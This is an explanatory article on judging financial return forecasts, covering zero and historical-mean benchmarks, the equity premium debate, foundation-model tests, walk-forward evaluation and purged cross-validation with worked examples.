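For a single share, the historical mean can be a weaker benchmark than a forecast of zero. Suppose a share has a true average return of 0.8 percent a month, a monthly volatility of 12 percent and five years of history. The average of 60 months has a standard error of 12/√60, or 1.55 percent, about twice the true average return. Its expected squared error in forecasting the next month is 144 × (1 + 1/60), or 146.4, compared with 144 + 0.8², or 144.6, for a forecast of zero. The zero forecast therefore has an R² of 1.2 percent against the historical mean, which a reader could mistake for skill.

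Someone forecasting an index a month or more ahead should therefore at least report the historical mean as a benchmark, and someone forecasting individual shares should report a zero return. Reporting the RMSE of every benchmark takes almost no extra work and shows readers which was hardest to beat.

### Has anything beaten the historical mean?

Economists have argued about this mostly for the equity premium, the stock market's return above a safe interest rate. Many papers had reported that variables such as dividend yields, earnings ratios and interest rates predict the premium, usually after fitting a regression to the whole sample. Goyal and Welch tested such variables out of sample in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, an early version of the study they published in 2008. They concluded that none would have helped an investor at the time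 predict the premium better than its historical mean.

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in 2008 that the regressions had too few restrictions. A regression on a few decades of noisy returns can produce a slope with the wrong sign, or predict that investors will accept a negative reward for bearing risk. Campbell and Thompson ruled out both, and many of the regressions then beat the historical mean by a small margin. The restrictions remove some of the largest and least plausible forecasts, so they work partly like shrinking. Both sides could be right about what they tested, because the variables may hold a little information that estimation error hides in an unrestricted regression.

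Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined 29 variables from 26 newer papers, along with the 17 from Goyal and Welch's original critique, using data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer predicted the equity premium significantly even in sample. Of those that did, half performed poorly out of sample. A few still worked reasonably well in both tests.

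A table in Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data to 2020, shows how far in-sample and out-of-sample R² can differ. A variable from a 2013 paper by Kelly and Pruitt explains 3.79 percent of the variation in-sample, with a t-statistic of 3.44, but has an out-of-sample R² of −2.21 percent. Of the first 32 entries, nearly all of them monthly variables, only six have a positive out-of-sample R². The highest is 0.74 percent, which would lower the RMSE by 0.37 percent. Entries further down include far more extreme values, such as 16.68 percent for a variable based on companies' accounting accruals and −11.57 percent for a well-known ratio of consumption to wealth. The accruals variable is annual, so it offers few independent observations, and a handful of years can produce a large R² of either sign.

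Combining weak forecasts may improve accuracy. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined forecasts of the equity premium from 13 variables over 1996 to 2019. They started with the weights that would have minimised past squared error and moved them towards equal weights, by an amount that also depended on past errors. One month ahead, the combination had a positive R² for every sample split, even where the optimised weights and the equal weights each produced a negative R². The highest R² across the splits was 5.41 percent, and the gains became smaller when they extended the data to December 2024.

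Forecasting individual shares gives a model far more data, since every month supplies thousands of returns. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared a range of methods and found that decision trees and neural networks predicted best, because they capture combinations of variables that a linear regression misses. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title, a linear model with more than 900 predictors had a negative out-of-sample R², and penalising large coefficients or reducing the number of dimensions restored a modest amount of predictability. The 2ρ condition explains why. With 900 coefficients to fit, much of the variation in the forecasts is estimation noise, which raises σ_f without raising E[rf], and a penalty removes more noise than information.

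The disagreement has therefore narrowed to fractions of a percent. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) puts the usual out-of-sample R² for daily returns below 1 percent, even in studies of many individual shares.

### Pretrained models against a forecast of zero

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many unrelated series, such as electricity use or web traffic, so that they can forecast new series without further training. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested them on about 18 million next-day returns of American shares from 2001 to 2023, minus the risk-free interest rate. They used a zero-return benchmark because historical means are noisy for individual shares. They computed R² for each year and averaged the 23 values, which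 keeps one volatile year from dominating the result.

The main comparison uses Chronos, from Amazon, and TimesFM, from Google. Rahimikia and colleagues tested both as released and again after fine-tuning, or further training, on share returns. They also trained smaller versions from scratch on American returns alone. For a conventional benchmark, they used CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The columns show how many past daily returns each model received, and the entries are out-of-sample R² in percent.

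| Model | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chronos (large), as released | −46.86 | −23.84 | −2.49 | −1.37 |
| Chronos (large), fine-tuned | −17.02 | −2.30 | −1.85 | −1.89 |
| Chronos (small), trained on returns | −3.18 | −1.43 | −0.65 | −0.59 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −27.96 | −11.81 | −3.86 | −2.80 |
| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −529.52 | −562.05 | −175.47 | −146.79 |
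| TimesFM (20 million parameters), trained on returns | −34.09 | −16.32 | −13.53 | −14.75 |

Every entry is negative, so a forecast of zero had a lower squared error than any of these models. CatBoost's R² was within a few hundredths of a percent of zero on average, but across the four input lengths it was about 0.57 percent for the smallest quarter of shares and −0.37 percent for the largest. Rahimikia and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller shares are more predictable.

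The large negative R² values come mostly from the size of the forecasts. When the correlation between forecasts and returns is close to zero, R² is about −s², where s is again the ratio of their standard deviations. The released Chronos model's R² of −46.86 percent therefore implies forecasts about 68 percent as variable as the returns. With 512 days of history, the figure is about 12 percent. This calculation is approximate because it treats an average of yearly values as a single test, but it suggests that a longer history helped largely by making the forecasts less variable. Fine-tuning helped Chronos at three of the four input lengths and made TimesFM 2 much worse at all four. Adding returns from other countries and data on company characteristics to the training data raised the small TimesFM model's R² by about 12 and 13 percentage points at the two longest input lengths, but it remained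 below zero.

A forecast can have a very poor R² and still contain useful information about which shares will do better. With 512 days of input, a released model called Toto had an R² of −110.78 percent, so its forecasts must have varied at least about as much as the returns. Yet Rahimikia and colleagues got strong results when they bought the tenth of shares with its highest forecasts each day and bet against the tenth with its lowest. The Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation, usually annualised) was 6.10 before trading costs, compared with 6.39 for CatBoost. Toto evidently ranked shares well but greatly overestimated how far they would move. Dividing all its forecasts by the same large number would have kept the ranking the same and removed most of the squared-error penalty.

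Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin ran a smaller test on shares of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. They forecast daily returns up to 20 business days ahead from ten start dates between August 2024 and February 2026. They compared six pretrained models with five networks that they trained separately on each share. Each share had two tasks, one for ordinary returns and one for log returns, and a pretrained model had the lowest MAE in eight of the ten tasks.

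In six of the ten tasks, even the best model had a higher MAE than a forecast of zero. The researchers tested ten model-stock pairs for a significant improvement over the zero forecast and found it in two, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google, both with a p-value of 0.0421. They did not adjust for the number of tests, and they caution that these two results are exploratory.

The same study shows how much better a model can look against a weak benchmark. Besides the zero forecast, it uses a weekly seasonal forecast, which predicts that each day's return will equal the return five business days earlier. If returns are independent, the seasonal forecast's error is the difference between two independent returns, so its variance is twice that of a single return. A forecast of zero would then have an R² of 50 percent relative to the seasonal forecast, and an MAE about 29 percent lower if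 returns are normally distributed. For Apple's log returns, the pretrained model TimesFM-2.5 had an MAE 37 percent lower than the seasonal forecast's but 2.9 percent higher than the zero forecast's.

The study's largest gains need checking before anyone relies on them. Each skill score is the percentage by which a model's MAE falls below that of the zero forecast, so readers can calculate the zero forecast's MAE from the model's MAE and skill score. For Apple's log returns, the TimesFM-2.5 figures imply a zero-forecast MAE of 1.01 percent and the Chronos figures imply 1.21 percent. The two should be identical if both models were tested on the same days. The mismatch also explains how TimesFM-2.5 could have the lowest MAE on the Apple task but a negative skill score, while Chronos had a higher MAE and a positive score.

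Moirai-2.0's result for Google is even harder to believe. Its MAE was 23 percent below the zero forecast's, which corresponds to an R² of about 41 percent if the errors are normally distributed. The researchers themselves describe values below 1 percent as typical in this field. Mismatched test days or a lucky stretch among ten short windows would be a more likely explanation than Google's daily returns being that predictable.

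## How should the history be split into training, validation and test periods?

An RMSE or an out-of-sample R² measures a forecaster's performance on particular days, so the choice of days can determine the result. A fair test gives the forecaster only the information that someone forecasting at the time would have had.

### A single split by date

The simplest design cuts the history into three consecutive periods. *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, a textbook section on simulated trading, gives an example that reserves the last 30 percent of the data for testing and splits the rest 70 to 30 between training and validation. For 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, that means 1,225 days of training, 525 of validation and 750 of testing.

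The result then rests on a single stretch of the market, and three years can easily contain only a rising market. *Scale or speed?* (Lyu and Lee, 2026) illustrates how much the test year matters. Lyu and Lee forecast whether the volatility of the American stock market over the next 21 trading days would be low, medium or high, and scored the forecasts in each of the 21 years from 2005 to 2025. They compared forecasts made from 14 summaries of past returns with forecasts made from the same 14 plus 29 more inputs. The smaller set was more accurate overall, at 54.3 percent compared with 50.3 percent (guessing would give 33.3), but it did better in only 14 of the 21 years. A researcher who had tested on one year picked at random would have had a one-in-three chance of missing the difference or finding the opposite.

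The starting date matters too, as the changing half-year results of Zhong and colleagues' bond networks showed.

Long horizons make the shortage of evidence worse. Two 20-day returns that start a day apart share 19 of their 20 days, so a test of 750 days contains only about 37 periods that do not overlap. With 37 independent outcomes, an estimated correlation between forecasts and returns has a standard error of about 0.16, three times as large as a realistic correlation of 0.05. For one-year returns, the same test contains only three separate outcomes.

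Hewamalage and colleagues describe a stricter variant, the fixed-origin test, in which the forecaster predicts the whole test period from its first day. A 400-day test then yields one forecast for each horizon from 1 to 400 days. They object that averaging these errors mixes very different tasks. On a random walk the expected squared error grows in proportion to the horizon, so the first 20 days contribute only about 0.3 percent of the total, and even excellent forecasts for the next week would barely lower the average.

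### Walk-forward evaluation

The remedy is to move the split forward and test again. Armstrong and Grohman (1972) did this with American air travel in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*. Starting from 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963, forecast 1964 to 1968, and repeated this until they had added 1967. This gave them 21 forecasts for each method instead of six. The extra forecasts were mostly for short horizons. Six of the 21 were for one year ahead, and only one was for six years ahead.

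Robert Pardo's 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* described a similar procedure for traders, called walk-forward analysis. A trader might find the moving average that worked best from January to March, apply it in April, then choose again using data from February to April and apply the new choice in May. Only the results from April onwards count. Tashman (2000) reviewed forecasting tests and recommended moving the forecast origin, re-estimating the model's coefficients and using several test periods. He found that few forecasting programs implemented such tests adequately.

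For a model with settings to choose, the procedure runs as follows:

1. At the forecast origin, collect every past example whose outcome is already known.
2. Set aside the latest of these examples as a validation block, and fit each candidate version of the model on the older ones.
3. Choose the version with the lowest error on the validation block.
4. If desired, refit that version on all the examples from step 1.
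5. Forecast each day of the next block, record the forecasts, and change nothing in response to the results.
6. Move the forecast origin to the end of that block and start again.

At the end, the researcher computes the error measures from all the recorded forecasts together.

Walk-forward evaluation gives a less noisy result because it tests on more days. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, generated 3,000 days of independent random returns and had a simple model predict the next 20 days' return from averages of past returns. The true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero. Over eight repetitions, a single test on the last 20 percent of the days gave an average correlation of 0.044, with a standard error of 0.028. Walk-forward evaluation over the last half gave 0.017, with a standard error of 0.015. These standard errors imply that individual results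 had standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.04. A researcher with one history and one 600-day test could therefore easily find a correlation of 0.08 in random data.

Walk-forward evaluation can also change the result, but comparing it with a single split is only fair if both cover the same dates. In the examples in *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, a portfolio that aims for the highest estimated return has a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 in a single split and 0.54 in a walk-forward test. The annual return of an equally weighted portfolio also drops, from 49 to 33 percent. Equal weights don't depend on estimates, so re-estimation can't explain this drop, and the two tests must cover different market conditions. Those conditions probably also explain some of the larger fall in the first portfolio's Sharpe ratio.

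### How much history to keep, and when to refit

An expanding window starts on the first day of the data, so the training set grows with every round. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest days as new ones arrive. If the relation between inputs and returns is stable, the expanding window is better, because the standard error of an estimated coefficient halves when the number of independent observations quadruples. If the relation drifts, old data bias the estimate towards the earlier relation, and a rolling window limits this bias.

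Hewamalage and colleagues add that the choice hardly affects methods that already give the distant past little weight. For short histories, they suggest starting with an expanding window and switching to a rolling one once enough data have accumulated.

An expanding window can end up with far more training data than a rolling window. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which covers 11 stocks, divides each stock's test period into five blocks and refits the model at the start of each. For Apple at a one-day horizon, the first expanding-window model was trained on 316 days of data and then used to forecast 1,034 days, from June 2002 to July 2006. By the fifth block, the expanding window held roughly 4,450 days, while the rolling window still held 252.

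In that study, "rolling" means refitting the model about every four years. In *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation* (2026), which forecasts a stock index using a large collection of small decision trees, it means refitting the model for every forecast, on the latest 800 days. A paper that reports only the type of window therefore omits how often the model is refitted.

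A model can still receive new data between refits. Tashman called this updating, as opposed to recalibrating, which means refitting the model. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's return as 0.06 times today's. It forecasts 0.18 percent after a rise of 3 percent and −0.06 percent after a fall of 1 percent, using the same coefficient both times. Refitting adds the latest days to the training data and might change the coefficient to 0.05. For some recurrent networks, even an update requires the software to run through the series again to rebuild the network's memory.

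Armstrong and Grohman compared a method that was refitted regularly with one that was not. They extrapolated from the growth rate over a rolling ten-year window, which they re-estimated every year. They also gave new data to an econometric model based on fares, speed, income and population, but kept its parameters fixed. Frequent refitting did not make up for the useful inputs that the extrapolation left out, and its average error was 19.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the econometric model.

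Frequently refitting a network takes a lot of computation. Someone who refits it daily over 1,500 test days and averages 30 training runs, as Sitaula and Opitz did, trains 45,000 networks. Refitting every 250 days reduces that to 180. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) compares schedules ranging from retraining at every step to never retraining, on data other than share prices. The test should use the schedule planned for real use, because results from daily refitting provide little evidence of how a model will perform when its owner refits it once a year.

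### Decisions that must not use the test block

Developers can spoil a test by making a decision about the model after looking at the test results, even if they never train on the test examples.

A common mistake is to use the test block for early stopping. A neural network trains in repeated passes through the data, and after too many passes it starts to memorise noise. Developers therefore measure its error on other data after each pass and keep the version with the lowest error. If they measure it on the test block, they keep the version whose random errors happened to suit the test days. Choosing between models on the test block has the same effect. Suppose ten models all have a true R² of zero, and their measured values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the ten will show an R² of about 0.8 percent on average. Genuine values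 for daily returns are usually below 1 percent, so selection alone could produce a publishable result.

Networks usually train better when all inputs have a similar range, so developers scale them by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, or by dividing by the highest value. They should calculate these numbers from the training data only and reuse them for the validation and test blocks. If an index peaks at 3,000 points in the training period and 6,000 in the test period, dividing every price by the highest in the whole history leaves all the training prices at 0.5 or below, so the training data contain information about the later rise.

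*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) keeps the roles of the training, validation and test windows strictly separate. It fixes every choice before a test block begins, then runs the selected version through the block unchanged. The procedure is called nested because each round of the main test contains a smaller forecasting test, on validation data, that is used to make the choices again for the next block. Lyu and Lee also use a nested procedure, choosing every year between three types of classifier and their settings on the last three years of the training window.

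When Lyu and Lee added new inputs to a standard volatility regression, they also included a candidate setting that penalised the additions so heavily that it returned the original regression. This let them fall back on the original if the new inputs did not improve validation results. A developer of price forecasts could include the no-change forecast among the candidates for the same reason. If it keeps scoring best on the validation data, the network probably adds nothing.

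An option that takes less computation is to choose the settings once, before the first test block, and re-estimate only the parameters afterwards, as the NEPSE study does. This causes no leakage, but the settings may be years out of date by the end of the test.

Validation data normally come from the end of the available history. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the most recent part of a gradually changing series may already show the change. But the newest data then don't help to estimate the parameters, unless the developer refits the model on the training and validation data together after choosing the settings. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026), for example, uses 2021 for validation before its 2022 test, so the training data end in December 2020. Without a refit, the parameters would be a year old on the first day of the test. A refit leaves no validation data for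 early stopping, so developers often reuse the number of training passes that worked best in validation.

The same study's next round validates on 2022, when the market fell, and tests on 2023, when it recovered. Settings chosen because they worked in 2022 may do worse in 2023. The test should include this risk because real forecasters face it every year.

### The gap that multi-day labels require

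Splitting by date is not quite enough when the forecast looks more than one day ahead. Suppose the goal is to forecast 20-day returns. The row for day s in the data table contains the inputs known at that day's close and a label, the return from day s to day s + 20. Nobody knows the label until the close of day s + 20. With H for the number of days a label covers, Li gives the rule that the usable training rows at time t are those with

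s + H ≤ t

For example, a researcher might split 2,500 days of prices into a first training window of 1,000 days and six test blocks of 250 days. The researcher fits the first model on the evening of day 1,000. The last usable row is 980, because its label ends 20 days later, on day 1,000. Rows 981 to 1,000 have inputs but no known outcomes yet, so the researcher has to leave them out of the training data.

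The same rule applies between training and validation. If the researcher validates on the last 250 usable rows, 731 to 980, the candidate models may train only on rows 1 to 710, because the label of row 710 ends on day 730, the day before the validation rows begin. After choosing the settings, the researcher can fit the final model on rows 1 to 980.

| Round | Rows for fitting the candidates | Validation rows | Final fit, expanding window | Final fit, rolling window | Test rows |
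|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–710 | 731–980 | 1–980 | 1–980 | 1,001–1,250 |
| 2 | 1–960 | 981–1,230 | 1–1,230 | 251–1,230 | 1,251–1,500 |
| 3 | 1–1,210 | 1,231–1,480 | 1–1,480 | 501–1,480 | 1,501–1,750 |
| 4 | 1–1,460 | 1,481–1,730 | 1–1,730 | 751–1,730 | 1,751–2,000 |
| 5 | 1–1,710 | 1,731–1,980 | 1–1,980 | 1,001–1,980 | 2,001–2,250 |
| 6 | 1–1,960 | 1,981–2,230 | 1–2,230 | 1,251–2,230 | 2,251–2,480 |

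The candidate rows are those for an expanding window. With a rolling window they would start on the same day as the final fit.

The last test block has only 230 rows, because the labels of rows 2,481 to 2,500 would need prices after the end of the data. That leaves 1,480 forecasts across all test blocks, covering 74 separate 20-day periods. The gap wastes little data, because rows 981 to 1,000 return in the second round, when their outcomes are known.

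Suppose the researcher ignores the gap and trains the first model on all 1,000 rows. The label of row 1,000 covers the returns of days 1,001 to 1,020, and the label of the first test row, row 1,001, covers days 1,002 to 1,021. If daily returns are independent, two labels that start d days apart have a correlation of (H − d)/H, which is 19/20, or 0.95, for H = 20 and d = 1. The two rows also have similar inputs, because they describe almost the same recent past. A flexible model that has memorised row 1,000 will therefore predict nearly the right label for row 1,001.

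With yearly refits, this leak affects only the first 19 or so of the 250 test rows. Refitting daily, which a researcher might do to be more realistic, makes it much worse, because every forecast then has a training row from the day before whose label overlaps its own by 19 days.

Published designs set the gap to the length of the forecast horizon. Lyu and Lee forecast volatility over 21 days and leave a 21-day gap before each test year. *Information Flow and Market Risk* leaves a gap as long as its forecast horizon before each test block, and another gap between the two earlier periods it uses for choosing parameters and for combining models. Removing training rows whose labels overlap the test block is a form of purging, which is more complicated when training data also come from after the test block.

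### Splitting a panel of many stocks

Many forecasters train one model on hundreds of stocks, using a data set called a panel, which has one row for each stock on each date. The split has to fall on the same date for every stock because stocks rise and fall together, so one stock's return on a given day is a good clue to the others' returns that day.

A random split of the rows ignores this. Suppose the market drops 5 percent the day after an index of expected volatility closes at 31.4. If the training data includes that date for 400 of 500 stocks, a flexible model can learn that a reading of 31.4 precedes a fall of 5 percent. It then predicts the fall for the other 100 stocks only because the reading identifies the date.

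Splitting each stock's own history at 80 percent can also leak future information into the training data. For a stock with data from 2000 to 2025, the test period starts in 2020. For a company that joined the exchange in 2015, it starts in 2023. The model therefore trains on the newer company's returns from 2020 to 2022 and is tested on the older company in those same years. Hewamalage and colleagues warn of this kind of leak, in which the training part of one series contains the future of another. Using a single cut-off date for all stocks, with the label gap before that date, prevents it.

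In *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, one model learns from 50 stocks without being told which stock a row belongs to. The 2022 test covers 251 trading days, so it yields 12,550 forecasts if every stock trades every day. They are worth far fewer independent ones. If the quantity to be averaged has a correlation of 0.3 between any two stocks on the same day, 50 stocks carry as much information as

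50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2

independent stocks. Adding more stocks hardly helps: with 500, the figure is 3.3. More test dates would help much more.

A split by date tests whether the model can forecast the later returns of the stocks it was trained on. Some developers make the stronger claim that it also works for other stocks. To test that, they must exclude some stocks from both training and validation, then forecast them on dates after the training period. Earlier dates are unsuitable because the training data would already contain market moves that also affected the excluded stocks.

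*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* adds a second portfolio with one more year of testing, to examine other stocks and market conditions. Because both change at once, either could be the cause of a poor result. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar stocks on the same dates would separate the two effects.

### Limits of walk-forward evaluation

The early rounds test models trained on little data. In the 2,500-day example, the expanding window grows from 980 rows to 2,230, with an average of 1,605. A developer who then trains the final model on all 2,480 labelled rows will use about 55 percent more data than the average tested model had, so the reported error may be too pessimistic. Li warns that the early rounds also favour simple models in comparisons, because complex models tend to gain more from additional data.

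Li recommends reporting each round's error beside the size of its training set. But in an expanding window, the error could fall either because the model has benefited from more data or because the market has become easier to forecast. Dividing each round's error by that of the no-change forecast removes the effect of volatility. Running a rolling window on the same blocks helps separate the remaining explanations, since its training size stays constant.

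All the blocks come from one history, however many there are. If a crash happened in the first 1,000 days, the model may have learned from it, but there are no recorded forecasts from the crash to show how the model would have performed. Li proves that no statistical method can recover a difference in risk that lies entirely outside the tested periods. Similarly, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that even a walk-forward test will greatly understate the error if a sudden break comes after the data end.

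*Backtesting with Historical Market Data* recommends repeating the walk-forward test on random subsets of stocks and dates. Its example draws 200 samples from ten stocks over 2017 to 2020, each with eight stocks and a two-year period. This shows whether a result depends on a few stocks or months, but the samples are far from independent. They all come from the same four years, any two share at least six of their eight stocks, and their randomly chosen periods overlap by about 16 months on average.

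Finally, the procedure does not stop researchers from using test results to change the model. A researcher who sees poor results in the third block, adds an input and runs all six rounds again has used the test blocks for validation, even though each model still trained only on earlier data. This is hard to avoid completely with historical data. Armstrong and Grohman acknowledged in a footnote that the years they "forecast" had already happened when they built their model. Lyu and Lee state that they designed their regression with added inputs after seeing the benchmark results, but fixed the design before scoring any of its forecasts. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the test data could have influenced the model.

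## Can cross-validation be used on financial time series?

Walk-forward evaluation leaves part of the history untested. In the 2,500-day example, the first 1,000 days were never used for testing, and the first model had only 980 rows to learn from. Cross-validation avoids both problems by letting a model train on data from after its test period. This can do no harm or make the results useless, depending mainly on how close the later data are to the test days and whether the market has changed.

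### Why shuffling fails with overlapping labels

In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the rows of data into k equal parts, called folds. The researcher trains a model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. With 2,500 rows and five folds, each model trains on 2,000 rows, and together the five models forecast all 2,500.

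Researchers in many fields shuffle the rows of a dataset before dividing them into training and test sets. This works well if the rows are unrelated, like patients in a medical study. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) compares financial data to blood samples after someone in the laboratory has spilled some of each tube into the next nine.

When labels overlap, shuffled cross-validation often puts nearly the same label in both the training and test data. Suppose row 1,000 has a label of +4.0 percent, the log return over days 1,001 to 1,020. The label of row 1,001 drops the return of day 1,001 and adds that of day 1,021. If those two returns were +0.5 and −0.3 percent, the label of row 1,001 is 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.3, or 3.2 percent. When row 1,001 is in the test fold of a shuffled five-fold split, row 1,000 is in the training data 80 percent of the time, and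 at least one of rows 1,000 and 1,002 is there 96 percent of the time.

A model that copies the label of one neighbour is wrong only by the difference between two daily returns. If daily returns are independent with variance σ², its squared error averages 2σ², while the labels have a variance of 20σ². Its R² is therefore

1 − 2/20 = 0.90

although nobody could have forecast these returns. Averaging the labels of both neighbours would raise the R² to 0.95.

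The model can match a test row to its neighbour in the training data without seeing the date, because neighbouring rows also have similar inputs. López de Prado points out that this leak improves test scores even if the inputs are irrelevant to future returns, which leads researchers to believe in patterns that don't exist.

### The case for k-fold

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) prove in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. These models forecast a series only from its own recent values, for example tomorrow's return from the last five daily returns. In their simulations and a real example, k-fold compared favourably with testing on the end of the series.

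Each outcome consists of a predictable part μ, which depends on the inputs, and an unpredictable remainder e. Learning μ from other rows is legitimate. Leakage would require information about e, and the errors in other rows provide none if they are uncorrelated with it. Bergmeir and colleagues note that this condition holds when a model is flexible enough to include a more suitable model as a special case, which is common in machine learning. A model that uses too few past values can leave a pattern in its errors, and k-fold cross-validation may then understate the true error.

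Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes that even these conditions make k-fold unbiased. Let m be the forecast for a row from a model fitted without that row. Its squared error is

(μ + e − m)² = e² + (μ − m)² + 2(μ − m)e

The first term is the same for every model, and the second measures how far the model is from the best forecast. Cross-validation therefore ranks models fairly, on average, if the last term averages zero. It does when the rows are independent, because m cannot depend on the left-out error. But in an autoregression, today's outcome is also an input in tomorrow's row, so leaving out today's row does not remove today's outcome from the training data. As a result, m and e can be correlated.

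Lusompa shows that the resulting bias can differ between models and change their ranking. The bias disappears as the sample grows, so it matters more for a few hundred monthly observations than for decades of daily ones. The argument is algebraic, and Lusompa doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

Overlapping labels are a more serious problem because they violate the condition that errors be uncorrelated. Two 20-day forecasts made a day apart share 19 days of unpredictable returns, so their errors are strongly correlated even if the model is perfect. Adding news or other companies' prices to the inputs also means the model is no longer purely autoregressive. A forecast of tomorrow's return from past returns alone comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

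### When the market changes

Even without overlapping labels, k-fold assumes that later data describe the same process as earlier data. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) tests how much this matters. It applies 11 evaluation methods to the first 70 percent of each series, then compares each method's error estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30 percent.

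In one study, cross-validation generally estimated forecast error better than a single split by date on artificial series with constant statistical properties. The study also compared the methods on 62 real series from various fields, half of them stationary, meaning that their average, variance and correlations over time stayed constant. Shuffled k-fold cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series and one of the worst on the other 31. Over all 62, the best method was to repeat a chronological split at randomly chosen dates. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, while the chronological methods tended to overstate it.

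These tests did not involve share forecasts, but share returns also have changing volatility, and their relation to any given input may change. Suppose a researcher trains a model on data from 2009 to 2020 and tests it on 2008. The model may have learned from those later years, which no forecaster in 2008 had seen, that sharp falls precede strong recoveries. Leaving a gap of several months between the training and test data would not prevent this.

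### Blocks, gaps, purging and embargoes

The first fix is to split the data into contiguous blocks instead of shuffling it, which is called blocked cross-validation. Five blocks of 500 rows have four boundaries. With 20-day labels, only the 19 rows on each side of a boundary have labels that overlap with labels on the other side. That is 152 of 2,500 rows, or about 6 percent, whereas after shuffling nearly every test row has a label that overlaps with a training row's label.

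In 2000, Racine proposed a second repair, hv-blocked cross-validation, which also removes training rows next to the test block, leaving a gap on each side. Removing neighbours without first forming blocks would not work here. After a shuffled five-fold split, a training row is kept only if none of the 38 rows within 19 days of it is a test row. The chance of that is about 0.8³⁸, or 0.02 percent, so a table of 2,500 rows would probably have no training rows left.

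López de Prado bases the gap on the labels. Purging removes every training row whose label period overlaps that of a test row. He counts label periods as overlapping even if they share only one date, so if the test block is rows 1,001 to 1,500, the researcher removes rows 981 to 1,000 and rows 1,501 to 1,520.

The embargo removes more rows after the test block. López de Prado suggests that about 1 percent of the data is often enough, which for 2,500 days is 25 rows, from 1,521 to 1,545. Their labels no longer overlap the test labels, but their inputs may still summarise the same prices. On day 1,530, for example, a 50-day average of past returns contains many of the returns the model had to forecast in the test block. In Lusompa's argument, a left-out outcome returns to the training data in a similar way. No embargo is needed before the test block, because a forecaster at the start of the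 test would already have known the earlier outcomes.

Of the 2,480 rows with known labels, 1,915 remain for training (rows 1 to 980 and 1,546 to 2,480). A walk-forward model at the same date would train on only the first 980.

The 1 percent rule is convenient but has little connection to how long the market's past affects its future. For the same share, it gives an embargo of 25 days with a ten-year history and 50 days with a twenty-year history. Li recommends first measuring how long the past has an effect, for example by the half-life of an input's correlation with its own past, which is the number of days the correlation takes to halve. The gap should then be the label's length plus two or three times the half-life. With 20-day labels and a half-life of 20 days, this gives 60 to 80 days.

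Labels that span long periods can make purged cross-validation impractical. With one-year labels and ten years of daily data, purging removes about 250 rows on each side of a test block of roughly 450, so it takes more rows out of the training set than the test block does. Using fewer blocks reduces the number of boundaries but leaves each model with less data to learn from.

### Five test paths from one history

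Purged k-fold produces one forecast for each day. López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation produces several, by testing on more than one block at a time. With six groups of consecutive days and two of them in each test set, there are

6 × 5 / 2 = 15

possible splits. For each split, the researcher trains on the other four groups, after purging and an embargo around each test group. The 15 splits produce 15 × 2, or 30, sets of group forecasts. Since a complete history needs six, the researcher can assemble 30/6, or five, complete test paths.

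The table shows how López de Prado assigns the forecasts. Each entry gives the two groups left out of the training data for the model that forecasts that row's group.

| Group being forecast | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | Path 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
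| 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 6 |

In the first path, for instance, one model forecasts groups 1 and 2, and four other models forecast groups 3 to 6. The researcher can compute a correlation or a Sharpe ratio for each path and see how much it varies between paths. *skfolio* (Nicolini, Manzi and Delatte, 2025) describes free software that creates both these splits and walk-forward ones.

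The five paths are not independent, because they all contain the same days with the same returns. A crash in group 3 happens in every path. Only the forecasts differ, and the models behind them share much of their training data. For example, the model that forecasts group 1 trains on groups 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the first path and on groups 2, 4, 5 and 6 in the second. The spread between paths therefore mostly shows how sensitive the forecasts are to the choice of training data. It is of little use for estimating how the result would vary if the market had taken a different course.

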